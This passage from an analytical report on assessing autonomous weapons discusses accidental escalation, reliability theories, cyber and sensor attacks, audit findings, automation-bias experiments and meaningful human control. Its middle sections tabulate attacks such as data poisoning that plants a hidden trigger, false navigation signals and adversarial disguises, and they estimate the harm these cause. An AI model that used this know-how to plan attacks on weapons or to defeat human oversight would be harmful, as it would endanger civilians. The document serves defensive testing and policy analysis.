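Two systems can also cause an accident together. In a third Patriot incident in 2003, a battery's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar, though nobody died. Because both belonged to the same side, the US military could at least have tested how they would interact. Enemies can't test how their systems would interact, since neither will show the other its software.

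Suppose armed drones on both sides of a border between two countries return fire automatically, and one fires by accident. If each side answers every shot with two more ten seconds later, the sixth reply will come a minute after the accident and consist of 64 shots. If each side instead fires, on average, half as many shots as it received, the exchange will die out after about two shots in total. Neither side can calculate beforehand which will happen, because each knows only its own rule.

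If a person had to approve each reply and took ten minutes, the two governments would have an hour to talk before the sixth reply. They might still choose to escalate, but they would have time to find out that the first shot was a mistake.

Scharre compares this danger to a stock-market "flash crash". On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10% of its value in a few minutes. The official report traced the start of the crash to a program that completed a sale in 20 minutes when it would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs then pushed prices down further. Researchers have disputed this explanation, and in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

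Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. War has no regulator that can order both sides to pause, which is why Scharre worries about a "flash war". The damage from a missile strike is also harder to undo than a trade, which an exchange can cancel.

The comparison is limited because trading programs can react to each other within a fraction of a second and keep doing so for hours, whereas the example weapon's munitions take up to two hours to search their area and can attack only once. A flash war is more plausible between fast missile systems that are ready to fire at each other. No known war has started this way, so the evidence for the danger comes mostly from analogies.

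Nuclear warning systems provide some of the closest military examples. In September 1983, a Soviet system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm. The incident shows the value of having someone who can question whether an alarm makes sense. It is less clear how close the incident came to causing a war, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

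### Can careful organisations prevent these accidents?

High-reliability theorists are more optimistic than Perrow. They study organisations that do dangerous work but have few accidents, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic control centres. They argue that people can operate hazardous technology very safely if they train constantly, take small failures seriously and learn from them. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories, and UNIDIR reproduces his comparison. The table shows four of his points beside the evidence from the Patriot accidents.

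| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | Patriot accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do backups help? | They can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They often cause accidents by adding complexity | Neither IFF code identified the Tornado |
| Does safety come first? | It is the main objective | It competes with other objectives | Doctrine told crews to engage early |
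| Does training work? | Constant training keeps operations reliable | Nobody can train for events they have not imagined | Training neglected false alarms |
| Do organisations learn? | Yes, through trial and error | Denial and poor reporting get in the way | The Army took precautions after the first shootdown, but exercises had already revealed poor IFF performance |

The Patriot accidents fit Perrow's description better, but they do not show that such accidents are unavoidable. Narrower classification criteria or a working IFF code would probably have saved the Tornado, and the military knew about the IFF problem before the war. In an MIT thesis, McCarthy analysed the shootdown using the engineer Nancy Leveson's method for finding weaknesses in how an organisation controls a hazard and identifying measures that could reduce the danger.

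The strongest evidence for high-reliability theory in Scharre's report comes from American submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. After the loss of USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced a safety programme called SUBSAFE, with strict controls on design, materials, construction and testing. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had since lost only one submarine, which had not been certified under SUBSAFE. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13. A drop this large is unlikely to be luck, though other improvements in submarines may explain part of it.

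Scharre doubts that armed forces around the world could apply the same standards to all their autonomous weapons. An army cannot learn from wrong strikes that it never hears about, whereas a navy always finds out when it loses a submarine, and its own sailors have a strong interest in preventing the next loss. Safety may also conflict with the mission. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who prefers radio silence to being able to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

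Supporters of autonomous weapons can also cite the long record of automated air defence, which is good evidence about similar defensive uses but much weaker evidence about munitions that search 100 square kilometres without a supervisor. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire without waiting for human approval, and these systems have not caused a series of runaway massacres. But armed forces use them in narrow circumstances, mostly to protect ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles and rockets. The systems attack objects rather than people, and someone nearby can physically switch them off.

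Even the record of defensive systems is hard to measure, because it's rarely clear how many hours they have spent in automatic mode or how many friendly aircraft flew past them. The Patriot's record may also be getting worse. Trench Art's newsletter article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* states that commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic modes after the accidents of 2003. It also cites unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024.

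Experts can disagree greatly about how likely a rare accident is. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers were closer.

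An analyst of the example weapon might face the same range of estimates for a fault that affects every munition. Over 1,000 missions, the lower estimate implies a 1% chance of at least one such failure, while the higher one implies about ten failures. The commander may be unable to tell which is right, but launching six munitions at a time instead of 12, and checking the results before launching the rest, would halve the worst case either way.

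## Testing how the weapon stands up to attack

An enemy who discovers a fault that affects every munition can trigger it deliberately. To assess vulnerability, testers therefore have to decide which enemy to imitate and then try to defeat the weapon as that enemy would.

### Vulnerable to whom?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) uses a definition in which risk depends on the threat (what an enemy intends and is able to do), the vulnerability and the consequences, so the same weakness can be serious in one war and trivial in another. If only a sophisticated electronic-warfare unit could feed the example weapon false navigation signals, a commander fighting a lightly armed militia could probably ignore this weakness.

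Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's access. Insiders have permission to use the system. Near-siders do not, but they can physically reach it, like a visitor touring a warship. Remote attackers have neither permission nor physical access. GAO describes one weapon system that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders. Calling that system "secure" or "insecure" would omit which attackers it kept out.

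An average success rate is not much use either. Suppose testers try 50 different tricks on the example weapon and only one works, but it works every time. The average is 2%, yet an enemy who knows about that trick will use it and succeed every time. The test report should therefore describe the best attack the testers found and what they needed to carry it out. If all 50 tricks fail, the testers cannot use the formula for error-free trials to put a limit on the danger, because their 50 ideas are not a random sample of what an enemy might think of.

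### Listing the enemy's options

Security engineers call the next step threat modelling. The assessor lists who might attack the weapon, what access they have and what they want. The assessor then works out which parts these attackers could reach, what would happen if they attacked those parts and what the weapon could still do afterwards.

Testers can easily overlook the enemy's aim. An enemy who wants to save their launchers would be happy if the munitions attacked nothing, while one who wants to discredit the attacking army might prefer them to hit a bus. A rule that cancels attacks under jamming would thwart the second enemy but help the first.

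| Attack | Access the enemy needs | Likely effect on the example weapon | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A transmitter within range | Munitions lose radio contact or a sensor reading | The other sensors |
| False navigation signals | A transmitter within range | Munitions search the wrong place | The sensor and the warhead |
| Decoys and altered appearances | Control of objects on the ground | Munitions ignore launchers or attack other things | Navigation and the time limit |
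| Corrupted training data | Someone who can add or change images | Hidden errors on certain objects | Performance on everything else |
| Intrusion into software or the supply chain | An insider, a supplier or a maintenance connection | Potentially anything the software controls | Physical limits, such as fuel |
| Capture | One intact munition | The enemy can plan better attacks | Everything, at first |

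False navigation signals are dangerous because they can send munitions that still work to the wrong area. Suppose the munitions search an area around a village with 300 ordinary vehicles and no launchers. On average, they will make 1.5 wrong strikes, compared with five in the area that the commander approved. But they have no correct target to find in the village, and the commander never considered whether a strike there would be lawful, so the lower number does not mean that the attack has made the weapon safer.

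Corrupting the training data may be the hardest attack to detect by testing. Suppose someone slips altered images into the training set, and the software learns to ignore any launcher with a certain mark on its roof. The sensor will still accept 90% of unmarked launchers and 0.5% of other vehicles, so it could pass every ordinary test of its error rates. Testers would find the problem only if they checked where the images came from and who had handled them, or happened to test a launcher with that mark.

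The assessor should also assume that the enemy will eventually capture a munition. On average, about 2.5 of the 12 munitions in each mission find nothing to attack and come down. If each carries a self-destruct charge that fails once in 20 times, the enemy can expect to find an intact munition about once every eight missions. The enemy can then test disguises on the real sensor. A weapon that resisted deception in its first month of use may therefore be much easier to deceive by its sixth, even if its software is unchanged.

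The last column of the table matters because no system can be completely secure. According to GAO, the Pentagon has begun to emphasise "cyber resiliency", which means protecting the most important parts of a system so that it can keep operating during an attack, perhaps with reduced capabilities. This makes sense for an aircraft, since a pilot can't shut it down and restart it in flight. For an autonomous weapon, continuing to operate may be the worst outcome, as it was when the munition ignored its jammed radio sensor and destroyed the drilling lorry. Testers should find out separately whether the weapon can still hit its targets under attack and whether it can still hold its fire.

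### What autonomy adds

Some of these weaknesses have little to do with autonomy. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a UNIDIR study of autonomous weapons and cyber operations, separates the weaknesses that all modern weapons share from those that autonomy creates or worsens.

Any weapon that runs on software is open to attack, whether or not a person chooses its targets. After a 2014 review, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester concluded that nearly all the systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. In piloted fighters as well as autonomous weapons, components from civilian suppliers can contain deliberate backdoors or ordinary mistakes, and an enemy can jam communications.

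Autonomy makes some attacks harder to notice. If a weapon is out of radio contact, its operators cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it. Even if they are watching, they may not recognise the signs. Vignard gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, partly through a move experts called "non-human". Operators who are used to a system making brilliant but surprising choices have one less way to tell that something is wrong.

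Long missions also give an enemy more time to attack. Vignard quotes an estimate that software flaws last ten months on average before anyone finds and fixes them. The Heartbleed bug stayed in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years. If engineers discover a flaw while a weapon is on a long patrol with little communication, they may be unable to repair the software, recall the weapon or shut it down.

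With machine learning, an adversary can also corrupt the training data or deceive the sensors in ways that people cannot see. When nobody approves each of the weapon's attacks, there is no human backup if the software goes wrong.

These added weaknesses affect some autonomous weapons more than others. The example weapon flies for two hours at most, so a hacker has little time to break in during the mission, and a munition with no radio receiver would have one less way in. An autonomous submarine on a three-month patrol would be much more exposed. The munitions may still spend years in a depot with an undiscovered flaw, but so may ordinary missiles. The most important added weaknesses for the example weapon are that an enemy can deceive its sensor and that nobody will be watching when this happens.

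An enemy who made one munition attack the forces using it might also put thousands of others out of use. Vignard points out that armed forces might ground the whole class of weapons while investigators tried to find out whether a malfunction, a human error or an enemy had caused the incident. They would need that answer before anyone could decide who was responsible.

### Deceiving the sensor

Vignard illustrates deception with a hypothetical self-driving car. An attacker alters a stop sign so that the car's software misclassifies it as another sign, ideally without a human driver noticing anything unusual.

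Researchers have carried out similar attacks on image classifiers using real objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier misread it as a speed-limit sign in all the laboratory images and in about 85% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) printed a plastic turtle with a specially designed surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of their photographs.

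The turtle result is more worrying for civilians, because the software mistook something harmless for a weapon. But both groups could inspect the software they were trying to deceive, which an enemy might be able to do only after capturing a munition. They also attacked classifiers that used only images. Stickers would not give a lorry the heat of a missile launcher, so a weapon that requires several kinds of sensor reading to match should be harder to deceive in this way.

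Suppose that an enemy manages to raise the example weapon's false acceptance rate from 0.5% to 5%. The sensor will wrongly accept about 50 of the 1,000 other vehicles, along with 4.5 of the five launchers. These 54.5 candidates compete for 12 munitions:

wrong strikes = 12 × 50 / 54.5 ≈ 11

correct strikes = 12 × 4.5 / 54.5 ≈ 1

The enemy loses one launcher instead of four or five, and the munitions hit 11 vehicles that the commander never meant to attack.

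If the enemy used disguises that worked 85% of the time, as the stickers on the stop sign did, they would have to alter only about 53 of the 1,000 vehicles to produce this result. Disguising civilian lorries as launchers would be hard to reconcile with the law of war, but that would not protect the drivers. The enemy might not need to alter any lorries. If the weapon normally relies on the radio reading to distinguish lorries from launchers, jamming it could raise the error rate for every vehicle in the area.

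Even a much weaker deception would do considerable harm.

| False acceptance rate | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 2% | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 1 | 11 |

At a false-match rate of about 0.75%, the sensor accepts an average of 12 vehicles, one for each munition. Above that rate, false matches use up munitions that would otherwise have hit launchers. Doubling the original rate adds 3.3 wrong strikes, more than half the increase from multiplying it by ten, so testers should not be reassured if they can only double it.

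### What the audits have found

Most published evidence on attacks against real weapons concerns intrusion into their computers. It covers weapons in general, and GAO withheld the names of the systems in its 2018 review, so readers cannot tell whether any were autonomous.

The review found that, between 2012 and 2017, testers discovered weaknesses that could endanger the mission in nearly all the major weapon systems that underwent operational testing. In one test, two testers broke into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Some teams used free software from the internet, and others looked up default passwords that nobody had changed.

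The operators often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. Another briefly put a system out of action by rebooting it, but the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A third system had an alarm that correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. All these systems had operators present, but a munition far beyond radio range has nobody monitoring it who could notice an attack.

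Programmes did not always fix the weaknesses that testers found. In one case, testers found that the programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment. Officials on another programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, but that fully testing an update could take months. An update that causes problems could be catastrophic in a missile, rather than the nuisance it would be in an email system.

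GAO's review of weapons under development is more likely to have understated the danger than overstated it. Most assessments lasted a few days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, whereas a determined enemy could spend years. The tests also tended to imitate attackers of low to moderate skill, and the ones that GAO reviewed did not look for counterfeit parts. Some officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received inside information, but the testers replied that this helped them imitate an advanced enemy in the short time available. The review could still have overstated the danger, because engineers may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the weapons entered service.

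More recent figures mostly show whether programmes have tested for weaknesses in time, rather than how many weaknesses they have. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 19 programmes on a fast-track route for developing weapons within five years. Only four had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to the next stage, compared with three out of 12 the year before. With so few programmes, the fall from 25% to 21% means little. The number of conventional major programmes carrying out such assessments before key decisions also fell. Several of the fast-track programmes had tested, or planned to test, later than recommended, which makes weaknesses harder to fix.

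Most programmes also lacked a strategy for "zero trust", the principle of checking every user and device, including those already inside the network. Some told GAO that they did not need one because their weapon had no network connection. But according to the 2018 review, an enemy may also be able to get in through a radio or radar receiver.

Gaps in testing can last for years, as they have for the Small Diameter Bomb II, the American glide bomb whose hit rates appeared in an earlier section. The bomb uses satellite navigation and an encrypted radio link. DOT&E judged the Air Force's cyber tests of it in the 2019 fiscal year inadequate because the test item did not represent the production version, and the testers lacked the documentation and engineering support to establish how sophisticated an attack they were imitating. In March 2026, DOT&E reported that these shortcomings remained, although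 the bomb was already in service. A buyer therefore has little evidence that an enemy couldn't take control of the bomb, though these shortcomings don't show that one could.

Better tests need equipment and people. In January 2025, Bertuca reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new threats such as AI, cyberattack and electronic warfare. A year later, DOT&E was still calling for major investment in equipment to imitate these threats. It also reported repeated difficulty getting permission from the civil aviation authorities to use a military data network during weapons tests.

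The office has lost staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes a GAO finding that reductions since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the same audit as a warning about the Pentagon's drive for speed. If the next few annual reports list fewer weaknesses, it may be because fewer people are looking for them.

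### Jamming as a reason for autonomy

Although autonomy can add weaknesses, it can also remove one. A weapon that needs a pilot or an operator's approval depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Vignard notes that some people see this as an argument for more autonomous weapons.

The war in Ukraine has made the argument much stronger. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. The report is good evidence of why armies want such drones, but it gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often the drones choose correctly. It also says British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The official may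 well be right, but what adversaries do has no effect on how well a drone can distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

The table below compares the example weapon with the version described earlier, in which an operator approves each strike. The operator still rejects four in five wrong matches and one in ten right ones, and munitions keep searching after a rejection.

| Enemy action | Autonomous munitions | Munitions with human approval |
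|---|---|---|
| No interference | 4.5 correct, 5 wrong | 4 correct, 1 wrong |
| Jams the radio link | 4.5 correct, 5 wrong | No strikes |
| Deceives the sensor | 1 correct, 11 wrong | 3.5 correct, 8.5 wrong |
| Does both | 1 correct, 11 wrong | No strikes |

If the enemy only jams the link, autonomy has a clear military advantage, because the autonomous munitions destroy 4.5 launchers and those that need human approval destroy none. If the enemy only deceives the sensor, human approval gives better results both militarily and for civilians, though it is far from a complete defence because the operator has to deal with ten times as many false matches. If the enemy does both, the munitions that need approval are useless, and for a commander who cares about civilians, the autonomous ones do more harm than good.

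The Ukrainian argument is therefore strongest against an enemy who is good at jamming and bad at deception. Such an enemy may get better at deception, because if jamming the link no longer stops the drones, the enemy has a reason to spend more on decoys and disguises. Jamming can also still disrupt autonomous drones, which have to navigate without a pilot, and it may have contributed to the misses in Alaska in 2025.

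Terminal guidance is a compromise between remote control and full autonomy, because the drone needs its link to the pilot only until the pilot has chosen a vehicle. In the Ukrainian trial of September 2026, the drones had to lock on from at least 500 metres away, so a jammer with a range of only 300 metres would have cut the link too late. If the jammer has a range of five kilometres, the pilot may lose the picture before a vehicle comes into view. The drone can then attack only if it selects a target by itself, so better jamming gives armies a reason to move from terminal guidance to fully autonomous weapons.

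## Checking whether human supervision prevents errors

Risk analyses often count a human supervisor as a safeguard, because someone watching the weapon can stop it before it attacks the wrong thing. How much this helps depends on how often the supervisor stops a wrong attack. In each mission, the example weapon's sensor mistakes about five ordinary vehicles for targets. A supervisor who stops 80% of those attacks leaves about one wrong strike, while one who stops 20% leaves about four.

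The analyst also has to count the correct strikes that the supervisor stops, because a supervisor who stopped every attack would prevent all five wrong strikes but make the weapon useless.

### What a supervisor needs

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes demanding conditions for human supervision from the political theorist Elke Schwarz. Supervisors need adequate information about the target, the system and the surroundings, as well as training, a predictable and well-tested system, and the chance to act in time. For a weapon already in the air, testers can check whether supervisors have the necessary information, time and competence, and a working means of stopping the weapon.

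To catch an error, the supervisor needs information that they can judge independently of the software. If the screen shows only a red symbol labelled "launcher", the supervisor cannot tell when the software is wrong.

The time a supervisor has to stop an attack depends on the last part of the flight. If a munition starts its dive a kilometre from the vehicle, at 50 metres a second, the supervisor has 20 seconds. The picture takes two seconds to arrive, the supervisor studies it for ten, and the stop command takes three, which leaves five seconds. If two munitions dive at once, the supervisor can check only one. The sensor accepts a vehicle about every 13 minutes on average, so simultaneous dives should be rare unless the munitions find a convoy.

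Competence includes knowing what launchers look like and which other vehicles the sensor tends to misidentify as launchers. To stop the weapon, the supervisor needs a working radio link and a munition that responds to the command.

A supervisor who usually has each of these things may still miss many errors. Suppose the picture arrives in 90% of cases. When it does, the supervisor has enough time in 80% of cases, then recognises a wrong target 90% of the time, and then gets the stop command through 95% of the time:

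0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

The supervisor stops about 62% of the wrong attacks, which leaves 1.9 per mission. If the munitions instead needed approval for each attack, a lost picture or a lack of time would prevent the attack. With the same figures, wrong attacks would fall to 0.3 per mission, but correct ones would also fall, from 4.5 to 3.1, even if the operator never rejected a real launcher.

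### Experiments on automation bias

Supervisors with all four things may still show automation bias and accept the machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator who approves an attack on a bus makes the first kind of error, and a supervisor who lets it go ahead because no alarm sounded makes the second. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves more trust.

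Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

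Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7.

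The 16% estimate applies to the very top of the AI background scale, where there were few participants; three-quarters scored in roughly the bottom third. A bigger limitation is that the main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so 25% is not an error rate. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, little better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help.

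*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to look directly at errors. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the right answer. When the AI's advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

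Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference. This is possible, but neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted these errors in their statistical model. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets were students, so the result may not apply to experienced officers.

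The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier trials, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on supervisors to let correct strikes through. The true figure is probably much lower, because the total appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer in those trials did not reject the advice. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet, and Kahn and colleagues count 516.

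*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot then gave an opinion chosen at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and in 67% of cases in an online experiment with 423. In the laboratory, 72% of first answers were correct, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed.

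The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the West Point figure also includes trials in which the cadet and the AI made the same mistake. But differences in the information participants had probably explain part of the gap. Holbrook's participants could not look at the symbol again, so they could check the robot's opinion only against their memory. They were also civilians, and the task was not meant to resemble real military targeting.

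One proposed remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues note that such measures reduced overtrust in a study of meal planning. But their own participants gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed, so committing to an answer first is not enough to prevent overtrust.

Some of this deference may not be specific to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After receiving advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their judgement. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not necessarily mistakes, but the result suggests that a second supervisor who hears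 the first one's opinion may be a less independent check than an analyst would hope.

All these experiments asked people for an answer, and none tested someone who watches a screen for two hours and has to interrupt an attack that will otherwise go ahead. Kahn and colleagues state that their design could not detect errors of omission. The experiments are therefore better evidence about human approval than about human supervision, where omission is the main danger.

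### Testing the supervisor

A supervisor's success rate depends on the weapon, the screen and the people, so an analyst can't take it from these studies. Testers can measure it by planting known errors in simulated missions with real supervisors. They should record how many wrong attacks and how many correct ones the supervisors stop, and how long each decision takes.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If supervisors stop 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate at which they stop errors could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. At five errors per mission, that would leave between 0.3 and 2.2 wrong strikes per mission. Stopping 160 of 200 would narrow the range to between 74% and 85%, but a test that size takes 40 simulated missions, or 80 hours of watching. The testers would also need a fair number of supervisors, because 200 decisions by one alert sergeant are weak evidence of how others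 would perform.

The planted errors should be vehicles that fooled the sensor, such as drilling lorries and cranes, because these may look like launchers to a person too. A supervisor who rejects 80% of ordinary lorries might reject only 20% of the vehicles that fooled the sensor. Multiplying the sensor's false acceptance rate of 1 in 200 by a supervisor's failure rate of 1 in 5 gives the correct share of ordinary vehicles that will be hit, 1 in 1,000, only if the supervisor fails on 1 in 5 of the vehicles that the sensor wrongly accepts.

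Testers should also avoid planting too many errors, because people who expect errors look harder for them. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the sensor could therefore make the supervisor less likely to catch its errors. Suppose engineers cut the false acceptance rate to 0.05%, so that only one in ten accepted vehicles is wrong, and the supervisor's success rate falls from 80% to 20%. Wrong strikes would fall from one per mission to 0.4, but an analyst who assumed the supervisor was still as vigilant would have predicted 0.1.

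A supervisor's instructions can cause the same failures as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If so, retraining the supervisor will help little until someone changes the procedures.

### Supervision in air defence

Air-defence crews have worked with automation for decades, and their experience is the closest real-world evidence on whether human supervision prevents errors. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems and examines well-known failures, including the Vincennes shootdown and Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. It cites an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems.

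They conclude that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations. This can happen without anyone deciding to remove the human, because as missiles get faster and engineers automate more steps, the crew has less to do and less time to do it. Bode argues that this sets a bad precedent because states may come to treat the little control that remains as sufficient. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, for instance, approved the shot but had little time to question the computer.

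The failures show how supervision can break down, but not how often. An operator who correctly refuses to fire rarely makes the news, so a study of famous accidents will miss most of the successes. A list of a system's features also does not show how its crews behave. To estimate a success rate, an assessor would need recordings of exercises and operations, including the uneventful ones.

### What counts as meaningful human control

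"Meaningful human control" requires more than a person's presence, because someone who approves whatever appears on a screen controls very little. Wood and Rebera, who cite papers on the idea by the campaign group Article 36 from 2013, list several reasons why people "in" or "on" the loop may be unable to intervene. They may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step or react fast enough, and may be subject to automation bias.

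There is no agreed way to measure meaningful human control. Lushenko notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "appropriate human judgement", although the latter puts more weight on a commander's ability to decide whether using the technology is wise. The December 2025 draft text from the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording sensibly allows less supervision for a gun defending a ship on the open sea than for a munition over a town, but it also lets a government argue that almost any arrangement suits its context.

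The draft is easier to check where it lists specific measures.

| Measure in the GGE's draft | What an assessor could observe |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | A named person recorded before launch why the expected strikes would be lawful |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | The launch order states each limit, and the munitions stay within them in tests |
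| The system cannot significantly change the mission's parameters without a human | The settings after a test flight match those before it |
| Timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | Stop commands work under jamming, or the munitions disable themselves on time |
| Measures against automation bias | Supervisors stop planted errors |
| Understandable interfaces and training | Supervisors can explain when the weapon is likely to fail |

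It is easier to show that supervisors lack control than that they have enough. Supervisors who miss eight out of ten planted errors are not controlling the weapon in any useful sense. The draft sets no threshold for sufficient control, so someone still has to decide whether stopping eight out of ten is enough.

An ineffective supervisor could be worse than none if commanders believe the supervision works. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at two US war colleges and found that they trusted AI more for strategic decisions when humans kept some control. He measured attitudes rather than behaviour. But if commanders also trust supervised weapons more, an ineffective supervisor might encourage them to launch missions they would otherwise refuse.

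### When there is no time to check

Supervision may be impossible if a weapon acts faster than people can think. Wood and Rebera give the example of high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough to intervene. Weapons that defend against missiles can have a similar problem. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second covers 14 kilometres in 20 seconds, so if ten arrive together, a person has two seconds to consider each one. Requiring a careful check of each would mean accepting that some missiles get through.

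This argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, because the enemy determines how much time there is to respond. It is much weaker for the example weapon, which spends two hours looking for vehicles. If its final dive is too fast for a supervisor to intervene, the designers could make the munition circle for another minute, though this would give the enemy more time to shoot it down. Another option is to have a second machine check the first. Wood and Rebera accept this in some cases, but they think people can notice morally important features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules.

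Others reply that a commander can exercise control without checking every attack, by setting limits before launch on where the weapon searches, for how long and for what. The GGE's draft includes such limits among its measures. It also says that weapons should allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a munition that nobody can recall might still comply.

The table compares several limits with a supervisor who stops 80% of wrong strikes and 10% of correct ones. The well-chosen area is a fifth the size of the original, and the commander has good reason to expect it to contain four of the five launchers and only 100 other vehicles. In the last row, the munitions attack only vehicles transmitting radar signals. This cuts the false acceptance rate to 0.05%, but only half of the launchers are transmitting.

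| Form of control | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5 |
| Supervisor | 4 | 1 |
| Half the area, chosen at random | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Well-chosen fifth of the area | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Four munitions instead of 12 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Only vehicles transmitting radar signals | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Halving the area at random halves the number of wrong strikes but doesn't improve the weapon's accuracy, and more than half of its strikes are still wrong. Using fewer munitions doesn't improve accuracy either, but it guarantees no more than four wrong strikes. Choosing the area well is much better, and in this case it spares more ordinary vehicles than the supervisor does. A shorter mission helps mainly by giving the traffic less time to change.

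Limits also continue to work when the enemy jams the supervisor's radio link, but they depend on accurate information. If the well-chosen area turns out to contain one launcher instead of four, the munitions will make only 0.9 correct strikes for every 0.5 wrong ones. False navigation signals can send the munitions outside the area. Automation bias can return if the commander simply accepts an area that planning software has suggested. And if a convoy of families enters the area after launch, the limits would not prevent an attack that a supervisor might notice and stop.

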